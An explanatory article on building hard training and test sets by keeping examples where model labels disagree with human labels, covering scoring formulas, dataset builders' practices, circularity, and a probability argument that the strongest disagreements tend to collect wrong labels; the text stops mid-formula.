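# Selecting hard examples by disagreement between human labels and model labels, and the risk of collecting wrong labels

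## What selecting by human–model disagreement means

Selection by human–model disagreement is a way of choosing examples for training or testing language models. A builder starts with a large set of examples that people have already answered, has a model answer them too, and keeps the ones where the two answers differ most. The aim is to filter out easy examples. Current models answer most ordinary examples correctly, and an example that every model gets right cannot show which model is better and gives a model in training little to learn. But a good model also disagrees with people when the people were wrong, so a set selected this way can contain many wrong human answers.

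Suppose a games company has 10,000 chat messages, each of which a moderator has marked as toxic or not toxic. These marks are the human labels. In a test, the answer key plays the same role. The company gives a language model the moderator's written rule and has it label every message without seeing the moderator's labels. A model used this way is called a model annotator, and a message on which the two labels differ is a disputed example. The company then computes a disagreement score for each message, which measures how far the model's judgement is from the human label. It keeps the messages with the highest scores, such as the top 1,000 or all those above a threshold. A cruder version, the failure screen, skips the ranking and keeps every message that one or more models fail to label as the human did. None of these steps tests whether the human label is right, so unless someone adds a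 check, that label goes into the finished dataset as the correct answer.

### The disagreement scores

Builders can compute the score in several ways, and the choice changes which examples rank highest. In the table, y is the human label, p(c) is the probability that the model gives to label c, and h(c) is the share of people who voted for c. H is entropy, H(p) = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), which measures how evenly probabilities or votes are spread over the labels. It is zero bits when one label has all the probability or votes, and one bit when two labels split them equally.

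| Score | Formula | Small example | What "maximal" means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mismatch | 1 if the model's label differs from y, otherwise 0 | Human "not toxic", model "toxic": 1 | Any mismatch; all disputed examples tie |
| Missing probability | 1 − p(y) | The model gives the human label 0.03: 0.97 | The model gives the human label no probability |
| Reward margin | r(chosen) − r(rejected) | 1.2 − 3.0 = −1.8 | The most negative margin; there is no floor |
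| Share of models opposed | models whose label is not y ÷ all models | 5 of 5: 1 | Every model rejects the human label |
| Distance between distributions | ½ Σ ∣h(c) − p(c)∣ | People 60/40, model 95/5: 0.35 | Votes and probabilities fall on entirely different labels |
| Entropy gap | ∣H(p) − H(h)∣ | Model 99/1 (0.08 bits), people 50/50 (1 bit): 0.92 | One side is certain, the other evenly split |

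Simple mismatch can flag a large share of a collection. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) compared three models with the most popular human label on BABE, a collection of texts that people sorted into factual, mixed and writer's opinion. The models matched the human label on 71.1%, 66.8% and 62.7% of the texts, so keeping every mismatch would select between 29% and 37% of the collection, depending on the model. When each word in a sentence has its own label, sentences can also be ranked by their number of mismatches, as *Detecting Label Errors in Token Classification Data* (2022) does.

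The missing-probability score ranks disagreements, but with three or more labels it can't always distinguish a weak disagreement from a strong one. If the model gives the human label a probability of 0.30 and two other labels 0.35 each, the score is 0.70. The score is also 0.70 if the model gives the remaining 0.70 to a single other label, which is a much stronger disagreement. The normalized margin, one of the measures in *Detecting and Rectifying Noisy Labels* (2025), separates the two cases by subtracting the probability of the model's most probable label from that of the human label. The margin is −0.05 in the first case and −0.40 in the second.

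Preference data need their own measure of disagreement because each example is a pair of responses with a record of which one people chose. A reward model learns from such choices to score responses, and it disagrees with the record when the margin, the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's, is negative. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) averaged the margin over ten reward models for each pair in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences between assistant replies. About a quarter of the pairs had a negative average, even though the models had trained on them. A pair of answers about how to study for a test had a margin of −5.86. A pair in which both replies asked what kind of running programme the user wanted had a margin of 0.0027, and a pair in which one reply refused to give out a singer's home address and the other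 complied had a margin of 9.16.

In the standard formula, a reward model gives the human choice a probability of 1/(1 + e^−d), where d is the margin. A margin of −5.86 from a single model therefore corresponds to a probability of about 0.3%, and ranking pairs by that model's margin gives the same order as ranking them by the probability it gives the human choice. Margins are not comparable across reward models, so a cut-off set for one model does not transfer to another. Wang and colleagues treated pairs with clearly negative margins as probable labelling errors, whereas someone collecting hard examples assumes the human labels are correct.

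With several models, the builder can calculate the share that reject the human label. Mickus, Sinha and Vázquez (2025), in *Your Model is Overconfident, and Other Lies We Tell Ourselves*, call this share the failure rate of the model pool. Even when every model rejects the human label, the models may disagree with one another. If the human label is one of four options, for example, three models can each choose a different one of the other three.

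The distance between distributions uses all the human votes, while the other scores so far use a single label. *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) proposed it for evaluating classifiers on questions people disagree on. With only one vote, the formula reduces to 1 − p(y), so it adds information only when the builder has collected several votes per example. Divided votes also limit how high the score can go. With two labels and a 60/40 split, the score can't exceed 0.6, so the highest-ranked examples are those where people nearly all agreed and the model favored the other label.

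Small panels add noise to measured disagreement. In *Evaluating Human-LLM Alignment on Visualization Preference*, Bakshi, Wang and Shahid (2026) had ten people and five models choose between two charts, for 24 pairs of charts, and compared the votes using a related distance, the Jensen–Shannon divergence. They pointed out that the baseline should be above zero, because even a model that matched the panel's true split would miss it somewhat in ten draws. The four strongest models were still about four times as far from the panel as such a model would be.

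### Disagreement Aware Active Learning and the entropy gap

The entropy gap comes from active learning, which uses the current model to choose the examples people should label next. *Which Examples Should be Multiply Annotated?* (Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé III, 2023) introduces Disagreement Aware Active Learning, a method that picks the examples on which the model's entropy and the annotators' entropy differ most. The annotators' entropy is unknown until they have labeled an example, so a second model predicts it. About 100 examples with several labels each were enough to train that second model.

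Baumler and colleagues simulated the method on existing hate-speech and toxicity data, aiming to predict the full distribution of human votes. For one attribute, whether a comment dehumanises its target, the method needed about 566 annotations to match the quality that the best competing method reached with 1,022. On one toxicity dataset, it needed 4% to 11% more annotations than ordinary entropy-based selection. Early in a run, it mostly picked examples on which the model was uncertain and people would probably agree. Later it shifted to examples on which the model was more confident than people were likely to be, and by then about two thirds of the labels it collected were for examples that already had one.

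These results give little support to keeping disputed examples with their existing labels. The method asks for new human labels on the examples it selects, so other people can outvote one careless label. The entropy gap also does not measure whether people and the model favor the same label. If ten people vote "not toxic" and the model gives "toxic" a probability of 1, both entropies are zero and so is the gap, which puts the example at the bottom of the list even though the disagreement is total. Baan and colleagues note this limit in their own version of the measure, which responds to confusion but ignores the order of the labels.

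In the chart study of Bakshi and colleagues, the four strongest models were more certain than the human panel on at least 21 of the 24 pairs, typically by about 0.9 bits. When a model's entropy is close to zero on nearly every pair, subtracting it from the human entropy changes little, so ranking by the entropy gap is roughly the same as ranking by how much people disagree among themselves.

### Disagreement among people and among models

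Human–model disagreement is different from disagreement among human annotators and from disagreement among models. Disagreement among annotators is usually scored as one minus the share of the most popular label, so a 3–2 vote scores 0.4. The same formula can be used with models as the voters. With two labels, the score is highest when the models split evenly, which Steck and Jaakkola (2002), in *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains*, give as the point of maximal disagreement in a committee. If five models all label a message "toxic" and a moderator labels it "not toxic", human–model disagreement is at its maximum, but disagreement among the models is zero.

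A moderator's mistake can push a message to the top of a list of human–model disputes, but it cannot raise the message's rank in a list based on disagreement among models, which can be computed before anyone labels the message. Model-only disagreement can still find difficult cases. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) had GPT 5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro label 825 utterances that experts had also labelled, and the models' majority vote became less accurate as they disagreed more. Models from different providers differed far more than models from the same provider, so a committee from one company would have been less useful for finding difficult cases.

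The scores also correlate less than one might expect. Mickus and colleagues compared them on sentence pairs that 100 people had each labeled for whether one sentence follows from the other. The share of models that missed the human majority label had a rank correlation with the entropy of the human votes of 0.35 to 0.40 on pairs from SNLI, but only 0.12 to 0.17 on pairs from MNLI. Disagreement among the models correlated even less with that entropy, at 0.19 to 0.24 on SNLI and roughly 0 to 0.14 on MNLI. The models were small, at around a billion parameters or fewer, and Mickus and colleagues think it plausible that more accurate ones would show higher correlations. One cause of the low correlations would remain with any models, though, because a committee gets the same score for internal disagreement whether it is unanimously right or unanimously wrong.

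### Four causes of a dispute

A high disagreement score shows that the human and model labels differ, but not why. An example from *The Hidden Assumptions Behind AI Labels* (Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez, 2026) can illustrate the possible reasons. A player in an online game sends another player the message "you are awful at this". Suppose the company's rule is that any insult to another player counts as toxic.

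The moderator may mark the message as toxic while the model passes it, perhaps because it contains no swear word. The rule plainly covers the message, so the model is wrong. The builder hopes to find disagreements like this one. If other models tend to make the same mistake, the message is a hard example, meaning that it is correctly labelled and difficult for models.

The moderator might also click "not toxic" by accident near the end of a shift, while the model outputs "toxic". The recorded label is then wrong in the strict sense that someone who carefully checked it under the same rule would reject it.

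The line may also have come from a friend, just after the player had laughed at their own terrible shot. The rule doesn't mention banter, so careful people could defend either label. The example is ambiguous, and neither the moderator nor the model has made an error. Such cases are common among disputes. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that human–model disagreement was concentrated on texts that people also disagree about.

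Finally, the moderator and the model may have followed different instructions. If the moderator applied the gaming rule and the model applied a hate-speech rule, which covers only attacks on protected groups, "toxic" and "not toxic" are each correct under the rule that was applied.

A model that gives the moderator's label a probability of 0.03 produces a score of 0.97 in every one of these cases.

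A model can depart from the labelling rule even when the builder has supplied it, so differing instructions are easy to overlook as a cause of disagreement. In *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) tested nine models on five toxicity datasets, each with its own definition. When given a narrow definition from another dataset, the models marked too few texts as toxic, by 7 to 12 percentage points, and when given a broad one they marked too many, by 9 to 13 points. Their stated confidence averaged between 85% and 91% under every definition, right or wrong, so high confidence from a model that disagrees with a human label doesn't show that it was using the right rule.

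Better instructions did not reliably correct the models' mistakes either. Definitions, worked examples and automatic prompt tuning together corrected only 34.8% of the mistakes that models made when given just the name of the task, and 20.8% of those made with more than 90% confidence. These figures count any answer that differs from the dataset's label as a mistake, so in some of the uncorrected cases the model may have been right and the label wrong.

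Some teams look for disagreements between human and model labels because they expose bad instructions. In OpenAI's *Using GPT‑4 for content moderation* (2023), policy experts label a small set of examples, GPT-4 labels the same set without seeing their answers, and the experts study the discrepancies to find where the policy is unclear. They then rewrite the policy and repeat the comparison. *Refining and Reusing Annotation Guidelines for LLM Annotation* (2026) groups the discrepancies by the pair of labels involved and starts with the most frequent pair. This grouping makes sense because a misunderstood rule, unlike an accidental click, tends to cause the same mix-up repeatedly.

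Wrong labels can also escape notice when the model has learned from them. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) audited a collection of 400,000 labelled documents in which nobody had specified the boundaries between categories. The resulting errors were frequent and consistent, so a model trained on the collection learned the mistaken convention and became confident in the wrong labels, and those examples never show up as disagreements. To use disagreement as a warning, a builder needs a model annotator that did not learn the task from the labels being checked.

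### Where the method came from

Researchers used models to choose examples long before language models existed. In *Query by committee*, Seung, Opper and Sompolinsky (1992) proposed training several models on the same data and asking for labels on the examples where the models disagreed most. Lewis and Gale (1994), in *A Sequential Algorithm for Training Text Classifiers*, used a single classifier. Their method, uncertainty sampling, asks people to label the texts whose estimated probability of belonging to a category is closest to 0.5. On news headlines, it cut the number of labels needed by as much as 500-fold.

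In both methods the person labels the example after the model has picked it, so a wrong label doesn't influence what gets picked. The theory behind query by committee also assumed noise-free labels, which Lewis and Gale called problematic for real tasks. They compared uncertainty sampling with the older strategy of training on examples that a classifier gets wrong. The difference, they wrote, is that uncertainty sampling has no labels to use, so the classifier has to guess which examples it gets wrong. Selection by human–model disagreement is a form of the older strategy, because the examples are already labeled when they are picked.

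Other researchers used the same information to discard examples. In *Identifying Mislabeled Training Data* (1999), which builds on their 1996 experiments, Brodley and Friedl trained several classifiers on part of a dataset and used them to check the labels on the rest. Their consensus filter discards an example when every classifier rejects its label. They recognised that this could also discard unusual but correctly labelled examples, which look just like mistakes. Later work on label cleaning kept this design. *Mislabeled examples detection viewed as probing machine learning models* (2024) describes a trust score that ranks examples by how probable their recorded label is, and a threshold below which the label counts as suspect. A label cleaner and a collector of hard examples can run the same ranking on the same pool, but the cleaner deletes the low-ranked examples that the collector keeps.

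Around 2020, dataset builders began to include examples only if a model's label differed from the human label. In adversarial data collection, people write or look for examples that a current model gets wrong, over several rounds, with a stronger model each time. This method produced Adversarial NLI, a set of sentence pairs, and DynaSent, a sentiment analysis dataset in which five crowd workers labelled each sentence. In adversarial filtering, builders instead took an existing labelled dataset and dropped the examples that models already answered correctly.

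## How dataset builders use disagreement, from their own reports

Most dataset builders who select examples by disagreement know that the human label, rather than the model's, may be wrong. Some have other people confirm the human label, some replace it, and others construct their examples so that the label should be right from the start. OpenAI has used the disagreements to rewrite its rules.

### Confirming the label of each failure

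*Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) is an early example of the first approach. Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether a passage makes a statement definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. The researchers gave crowd workers a passage and one of these three labels, and asked them to write a statement that fit the label but that a model would misjudge. The workers saw the model's probabilities after each attempt and could try again, up to five times in the first round and ten times in the next two. They therefore wrote new examples for a label chosen in advance, instead of searching an existing pool for examples the model got wrong.

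A writer can also "fool" a model by writing a statement that doesn't fit the assigned label, so two other people checked each apparent success, and a third broke any tie. Over the three rounds, the model's label differed from the writer's on 18.54% of all examples. The checkers confirmed about half of these, or 9.52% of all examples, as real model errors. They confirmed 62% of apparent errors in the first round, when writers faced a BERT model, and 49% in both later rounds, when writers faced a set of stronger RoBERTa models. The later writers also had more attempts per passage, so the stronger models are only one possible reason for the drop. The unconfirmed half includes ambiguous statements as well as wrong labels.

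The check worked well on the examples it covered. A linguist read 500 confirmed failures from each round and found 3% to 4% of them ambiguous or debatable. The development and test sets contain only confirmed failures, but the training set also contains unchecked examples that the model got right. Nie and colleagues trained models on equal amounts of each kind and found that confirmed failures helped much more. In the later rounds, models trained on the unchecked examples did no better than guessing.

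Dataset builders still select questions that models get wrong, now using far stronger models. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wanted to measure how reliably models handle tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The Google team wrote new questions and kept each one only if at least one of five models answered it wrong at least once in four tries. They then wrote four close variants of each question, applying a similar rule with seven models. This left 315 families of five questions.

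Four people who had not worked on a question then answered its original version without tools. The team dropped 64 families in which fewer than three of the four gave the recorded answer. A reviewer also checked all 248 human answers marked wrong, and attributed 244 to the person's mistake and only four to the question or its recorded answer. An audit of the remaining 251 families still removed another 115, or 46%. In these, the original question or at least two of the variants were ambiguous, had an inaccurate recorded answer, changed the task or caused automatic grading errors.

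All of these causes contributed to the 115, so 46% is not a label error rate. It is still high for questions that had already passed a test with four human solvers. One reason may be that the solvers saw only the original questions, while the audit also covered the variants.

The finished test has 136 families of four questions, and there is good evidence that most of its recorded answers are right. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best of the 18 models tested, gave the recorded answer 97.8% of the time, which would be very unlikely if many of those answers were wrong. This evidence is a little weaker because the team used some tested models' outputs to choose which questions to audit, and removing questions where models disagree with the recorded answer raises the models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 also reviewed the answers marked wrong and flagged only 3% as possibly correct or defensible, though it was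 one of the tested models.

A few doubtful questions may remain. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, and 78 of the 108 attempts at it were wrong, while the other three questions had 11 failures in total. The family had passed the manual audit, so the variant may simply be hard. But a wrong recorded answer would produce the same pattern, and nobody had asked four people to solve the variants.

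Other recent projects also have people review failures. *SABRE* (2026), a method for building tests of models that read images, keeps the candidates that a filter model answers wrongly. It warns that such a failure measures difficulty, not validity, because the image, question or reference answer may be at fault, and it requires a person to verify every candidate. *ARCH-B* (2026) started with 2,200 generated questions and manually reviewed the 1,013 that at most two of four models answered correctly. All four models had missed 147 of these, which might have been difficult, ambiguous or invalid.

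### Replacing the old labels: WhoSaidIt

Duolingo, the language-learning company, used disagreement to decide which old labels to redo. The characters in its app speak short sentences, and the company tags each sentence with what it reveals about the speaker, so that a child character doesn't talk about having grandchildren. *WhoSaidIt* (Gao, Monroe and colleagues, 2026) started from about 195,000 short texts in 22 languages. The labels were noisy. Most texts were labelled for only some of the nine attributes, which include male, child, parent and vegetarian, and the instructions were so general that annotators relied heavily on their own judgement.

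The team did not have the resources to relabel everything. They first used GPT-4o to look for patterns in small samples of the old labels, and language experts turned the useful ones into more detailed guidelines. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then labelled a larger sample using prompts based on these guidelines. The team scored each text by whether the new label differed from the old one, and drew about two texts with differing labels for every one with matching labels. They ended up with about 3,000 texts for each of six attributes and 2,362 for each of the other three, in 11 languages.

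One annotator per language relabelled these texts without seeing Claude's answers. A senior expert audited a random sample and reviewed some of the cases where the annotator and the model still differed. The annotator's label was kept unless there was clear evidence against it. Because each language had only one main annotator, Gao and colleagues could not measure how much two people would agree under the new guidelines, and they list this as a limitation.

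They measured agreement between the new and old labels using Cohen's kappa, κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed share of agreements and p_e is the share expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For the two gender labels, it was above 0.9 in Japanese and Italian but below 0.1 in English and Chinese. Across all 11 languages, it was 0.80 for "elderly" and 0.12 for "child".

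Much of the change in the English gender labels came from a new rule, so a kappa below 0.1 does not necessarily mean that the old labels were almost worthless. Some annotators had inferred a speaker's gender from the speaker's partner, so "My wife is smart" would count as male. The new guidelines rule this out unless the text gives explicit support, and in the finished dataset that sentence is labelled only "adult". Before the relabelling, Claude had identified 56% of the texts that people had marked as male and 46% of those they had marked as female, and the team attributed the gap mainly to this question. Claude was using the new rule, while the old labels followed the previous one, so many of the disagreements came from different instructions rather than mistakes by either side.

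Two thirds of the relabelled texts were selected because a model's label differed from the old one, so the agreement figures are also probably lower than they would be for the whole corpus.

The old annotators did make mistakes, mostly by missing attributes. Measured against the new labels, they had often found only about half of the texts with a given attribute. For example, they missed an Italian sentence meaning "This doesn't look vegetarian!", which counts as vegetarian. For gender, however, Gao and colleagues say that the old annotators had found more than 80% of the cases, and that for eight of the nine attributes more than 90% of the old positive labels were right. Those numbers are hard to reconcile with overall kappas of 0.23 for male and 0.17 for female on the same texts, so it's unclear how much of the gender labelling the team had to correct.

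### Planting the error

Dataset builders can also get a reliable label by creating the mistake themselves. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, did this to test model judges, which compare two answers to a question and pick the better one. They took 2,092 questions from public datasets and used GPT-4o to turn the short correct answers into explanations. GPT-4o then wrote a second answer to each question with one planted flaw: an invented fact, reversed logic, an overclaim or a missing condition. They always labelled the answer without the planted flaw as the better one.

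Most of the seven judges scored above 90% on most measures, which left little room to compare them. Li and colleagues therefore selected a hard subset consisting of the 245 items (11.7% of the total) that at least one judge got wrong.

Their label checks did not focus on these 245 items. GPT-4o rated how subtle each planted flaw was, and one of the researchers read the 431 items whose flaws remained too obvious after several attempts and confirmed that the flaw was there. That check can't rule out a mistake in the supposedly correct answer, which could come from the original dataset or from GPT-4o's explanation. The failure screen would tend to select items with such a mistake.

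The subset also had a different mix of flaws from the full set, with more of the kinds that these seven judges handled badly. Invented facts made up 25% of all items but 62% of the hard ones, while reversed logic fell from 25% to under 7%.

### Changing the rules

For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each ranked four responses to a series of prompts, mostly on subjects where people reasonably differ. A model then ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's written description of how its models should behave. The people and the model agreed about 80% of the time. Their disagreements were concentrated in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

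OpenAI used the largest gaps to propose changes to the Model Spec. In one version, a reasoning model suggested changes and selected those that brought the ranker's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the rankings and drafted changes by hand. The researcher noticed some things the automated version missed, such as a case where participants would want a model to notice indirect signs of suicidal intent. OpenAI adopted some proposals, deferred others and rejected the rest on principle or because they weren't feasible.

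OpenAI asked participants for their own preferences, so nobody's ranking was a wrong label. A difference between their rankings and the model ranker's could mean that the Model Spec was unclear, that people disliked what it required, or that the ranker had misinterpreted it. OpenAI acknowledged the last possibility, noting that the ranker had already learned from human preference data and that another base model might interpret the same text differently. OpenAI also did not check the final proposals with the participants, so it can't be sure that the changes matched what they wanted. The method is similar to OpenAI's earlier work on content moderation, but with ordinary people in place of policy experts.

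### Circularity

When a builder uses a model's mistakes to choose examples and then scores the same model on them, the result is circular. Suppose a model answers 90% of a large pool correctly and the builder keeps only the 10% it gets wrong. That model will score zero on the new test, while a second model that is equally accurate on the pool but makes unrelated mistakes will score about 90%.

With several models in the screen, the penalty is smaller and easy to calculate. If the builder keeps every example that at least one model gets wrong, the selected set contains all of each model's mistakes. A model's score on that set is 1 − e/S, where e is its error rate on the full pool and S is the share of the pool selected. In the hard subset of Li and colleagues, S is 11.7%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 89.7% on it and GPT-4o-mini scored about 27%, which corresponds to error rates of roughly 1.2%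 and 8.5% on the full set. These rates are approximate because the reported scores may also cover reordered or reworded versions of the items. Selection widened the gap between the two judges from about 7 points to more than 60. Guessing would have given 50%, so GPT-4o-mini's score mostly reflects how Li and colleagues chose the items.

The BERT model that served as the opponent in the first round of Adversarial NLI scored zero on that round's test set, by design. This disadvantage can persist even after a model of the same type is trained on similar examples. Nie and colleagues trained RoBERTa and XLNet, another type of model, on the same combination of all three rounds and older data. RoBERTa beat XLNet by 6 points on the first round's test set but trailed it by 2 and 4 points on the second and third, where the writers had tried to fool RoBERTa models.

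In *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) filtered four existing test sets with each of 18 models in turn. For each model, they trained simple classifiers on its internal representations of the examples and removed the examples that most of the classifiers predicted correctly. Filtering with stronger models made the tests harder for all the models. On MNLI, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for random guessing.

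Phang and colleagues found that the ranking of the models depended on which one had done the filtering, and that a model did especially badly when it shared a pretrained base with the filter. Some of this instability could be noise, because a few examples can reorder models that all score close to chance. They also found that filtering favoured examples on which human annotators had disagreed, so the comparison between models depended on the most contested labels. In a small test in *Disagreement-Guided Agentic Data Curation for Multimodal Safety* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), trained experts also disagreed with each other more often on images chosen by model disagreement (24%) than on ordinary ones (17%).

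Circularity can also favor the model that selected the examples if people relabel the disputed ones. Each time Duolingo's annotators sided with Claude 3.7 Sonnet against an old label, the selection had added a text that Claude got right. Claude later scored highest of four models on five of the nine attributes. Gao and colleagues caution that the sampling may have biased Claude's scores, but they can't say in which direction or by how much.

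### The builders' remedies

The simplest remedy is to test models that were not used in the selection. Kelly and colleagues scored 18 models, 16 of which came out after question collection had ended. Gao and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 for the reference scores on their public release, partly because they had not used it in the sampling.

New models can still inherit weaknesses from older ones. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (2026) examined MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice test MMLU whose builders used a panel of models to filter out easy questions. The filter's estimated effect on the panel models' scores was only 1.57 points, and about 14% of same-size groups of models from outside the panel showed an effect at least as large. Among the 35 systems that scored at least 30%, the filter changed the order of 7 out of 595 pairs, within the range for comparable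 random selections. But it reversed 315 pairs that matched a descendant of the panel model Llama-2-7b with an unrelated system, while comparable selections reversed only 34 to 44. Circularity may therefore be a small problem for capable models with no close relative in the panel, but it can be a large one for descendants of a panel model.

Li and colleagues built a second hard subset without looking at the judges' mistakes. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro edit a sample of the original items, adding a small flaw to the better answer and some correct statements to the worse one. This worked for 139 of about 288 items. In the first subset, Claude Haiku 4.5 had beaten the larger Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 11 points at noticing omitted conditions, but on the new items Sonnet was slightly ahead, with a difference well within the margin of error. In both subsets, the judges with the best overall scores were not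 the best at noticing omissions.

Avoiding circularity in this way created a new risk of wrong labels, because careful people may disagree about which answer is better once the better one has a flaw and the worse one has extra merits. On the 30 omission items in the new subset, five of the seven judges scored between 33% and 38%, below the 50% expected from guessing. These judges may have shared a blind spot, or some of the recorded labels may have become debatable. Although the new subset didn't depend on the judges' earlier mistakes, it still wasn't independent of the judges, because Gemini 2.5 Pro was also one of them.

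Nie and colleagues used several RoBERTa models in the later rounds and picked one at random for each attempt, so that writers could not exploit the quirks of a single model. RoBERTa's scores on those rounds suggest that writers could still exploit weaknesses that RoBERTa models share. Nie and colleagues noted that a more varied group of models would be easy to add.

Some builders try to show that their selected examples are hard for other models too. *CaTS-Bench* (2025), a test of how well models describe time series, includes a hard subset of about 7,000 questions that Qwen 2.5 Omni got wrong. Five other models scored between 5 and 29 points lower on these than on questions Qwen had answered correctly. This is reasonable evidence that the subset isn't hard only for Qwen, but it doesn't show that the labels are correct. If a recorded answer is wrong, other competent models will also fail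 to give it, so a subset full of wrong labels would also produce lower scores. *CaTS-Bench* also releases the full set of 38,400 questions, which at least lets others compare it with the hard subset.

*JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of medical safety, kept harmful questions that at least two of five model families refused to answer. Refusing was the safe response, so any bias should favour the models used for filtering. The builders compared models from those five families with three other models and found a large difference, which they attributed to the strong Claude and GPT models in the first group. That may be right, but three other models are too few to separate a model's general quality from the effect of the filter.

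### What the builders' own reports cannot show

None of these reports measures error enrichment, which is how much higher the share of wrong labels is among the selected examples than in the whole pool. To measure it, people would have to judge a random sample from the pool and a sample of the selected examples, under the same instructions and without knowing which sample each example came from. Builders have little reason to do this, because they need a clean final dataset and judging discarded examples doesn't improve it.

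In Adversarial NLI, other people checked the examples that the model appeared to get wrong and rejected about half of them. Nobody checked the examples on which the model and the writer agreed, so we don't know how much disagreement raised the chance that an example was bad. If a quarter of the agreed examples would also have been rejected, the writers were often careless and disagreement only doubled the rejection rate, but if almost none would have been, disagreement was a very strong sign of a bad example.

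Duolingo came closest to having the right data. A third of the texts its annotators relabelled were ones on which Claude had agreed with the old label, so the team could have compared how often annotators overturned the old label when Claude agreed with it and when Claude disagreed. The published kappas combine the two groups. Even separate counts would mix labelling errors with changes to the guidelines, unless someone also judged the old labels by the guidelines in force at the time.

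## The probability argument for why strong disagreement collects wrong labels

The builders' reports don't measure error enrichment, but elementary probability shows how large it can be. A model rejects a label when its own answer differs from that label. Three quantities determine what share of the disputed examples have wrong labels: e, the share of wrong labels in the whole pool; b, the chance that the model rejects a wrong label; and a, the chance that it rejects a right one.

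Wrong labels that the model rejects make up a share eb of the pool, and right labels that it rejects make up (1 − e)a. Bayes' rule gives the share of disputes in which the human label is wrong:

share of wrong labels among disputes = eb / (eb + (1 − e)a)

The denominator is the share of the whole pool that ends up in dispute. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) writes the formula for failure screens this way, as the pool's error rate times the share of wrong labels that survive the screen, divided by the share of all examples that survive. Selection raises the error rate whenever b is larger than a. Because b can't exceed 1, the error rate among disputes is at most the pool's error rate divided by the share of the pool in dispute, which the builder can count. If 5% of the labels are wrong and a quarter of the pool is in dispute, at most 20% of the disputes have wrong labels. If only 6% of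 the pool is in dispute, the limit is 83%.

### A worked example

Suppose that 500 labels in a pool of 10,000 are wrong. The table compares three models that each disagree with 90% of the wrong labels and differ only in how often they err on the 9,500 correctly labelled examples.

| Model's error rate on correctly labelled examples | Right labels it rejects | Wrong labels it rejects | Share of disputes with a wrong label |
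|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |
| 5% | 475 | 450 | 49% |
| 1% | 95 | 450 | 83% |

Disagreement becomes a worse sign of difficulty as the model improves. If the model's error rate falls from 20% to 1%, 95% of the hard examples drop out of the disagreements, but all the wrong labels remain. A builder who switches to a stronger model to find harder examples will therefore collect a set with a larger share of annotation mistakes.

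When a model with 99% accuracy rejects a label, the probability that the label is wrong can be well below 99%. It is 83% in the table, and would be 31% in a cleaner pool with only 0.5% wrong labels. This probability depends on how the model's error rate compares with the annotators'. With two possible labels, a model rejects a wrong label exactly when it answers correctly, so b is 1 − a if the model is equally accurate on mislabelled examples. The formula then gives more than half exactly when e is larger than a, so most rejected labels are wrong if the annotators make more mistakes than the model does.

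A value of 0.9 for b may be too high. In Guo's experiments with image classifiers, a typical single model rejected only 53% of the wrong labels on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 47% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. If b is 0.5, the shares in the table become 12%, 34% and 72%, so the pattern remains. The CIFAR-10 models rejected far fewer right labels than the ImageNet models did, and Guo thinks this may be why the strictest screens concentrated wrong labels more on CIFAR-10.

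### Why the strongest disagreements are the most suspect

Builders usually keep the strongest disagreements, and Bayes' rule can also be applied to a single example. Take two possible labels, and let p be the probability that the model gives to the human label. Assume that the model is calibrated, meaning that labels to which it gives 3% turn out to be correct 3% of the time, and that annotators err at the same rate on every example. The odds that the human label is wrong are then

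(1 − p)/p × e/(1 − e)

In a pool with 5% wrong labels, a human label to which the model gives a probability of 0.30 has an 11% chance of being wrong. At 0.03, which corresponds to a missing-probability score of 0.97, the chance is 63%, and at 0.003 it is 95%. When a calibrated model gives the human label a probability below the pool's error rate, the label is more likely wrong than right. Selecting hard examples from the top of a list ranked by disagreement therefore collects the labels most likely to be wrong.

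This result is weaker when the model is overconfident. If classes that the model gives a 3% probability are correct for 20% of examples, the chance that a human label choosing one of them is wrong falls from 63% to 17%. This is a realistic concern, because Casanova and colleagues' toxicity models were about as confident under the wrong definition as under the right one.

### Adding more models

A builder can also make the selection stricter by requiring several models to reject the label. Brodley and Friedl derived the probabilities for their label-cleaning filters, and the same formulas apply here. If the models' errors are independent, the chance that all of them reject a right label is the product of their individual chances. The table applies this to the same pool, using models that each reject 20% of right labels and 90% of wrong ones.

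| Rule for keeping an example | Right labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one of two models fails | 3,420 | 495 | 13% |
| A single model fails | 1,900 | 450 | 19% |
| At least two of three fail | 988 | 486 | 33% |
| Both of two fail | 380 | 405 | 52% |
| All of three fail | 76 | 365 | 83% |
| All of five fail | 3 | 295 | 99% |

Three mediocre models with independent errors thus produce as high a share of wrong labels as one model with an error rate of 1%. But if the models all made identical errors, the share would be 19% in every row, because models after the first would add no information.

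Real models fall somewhere in between. For two models with error rates p₁ and p₂, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the rate at which both err as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

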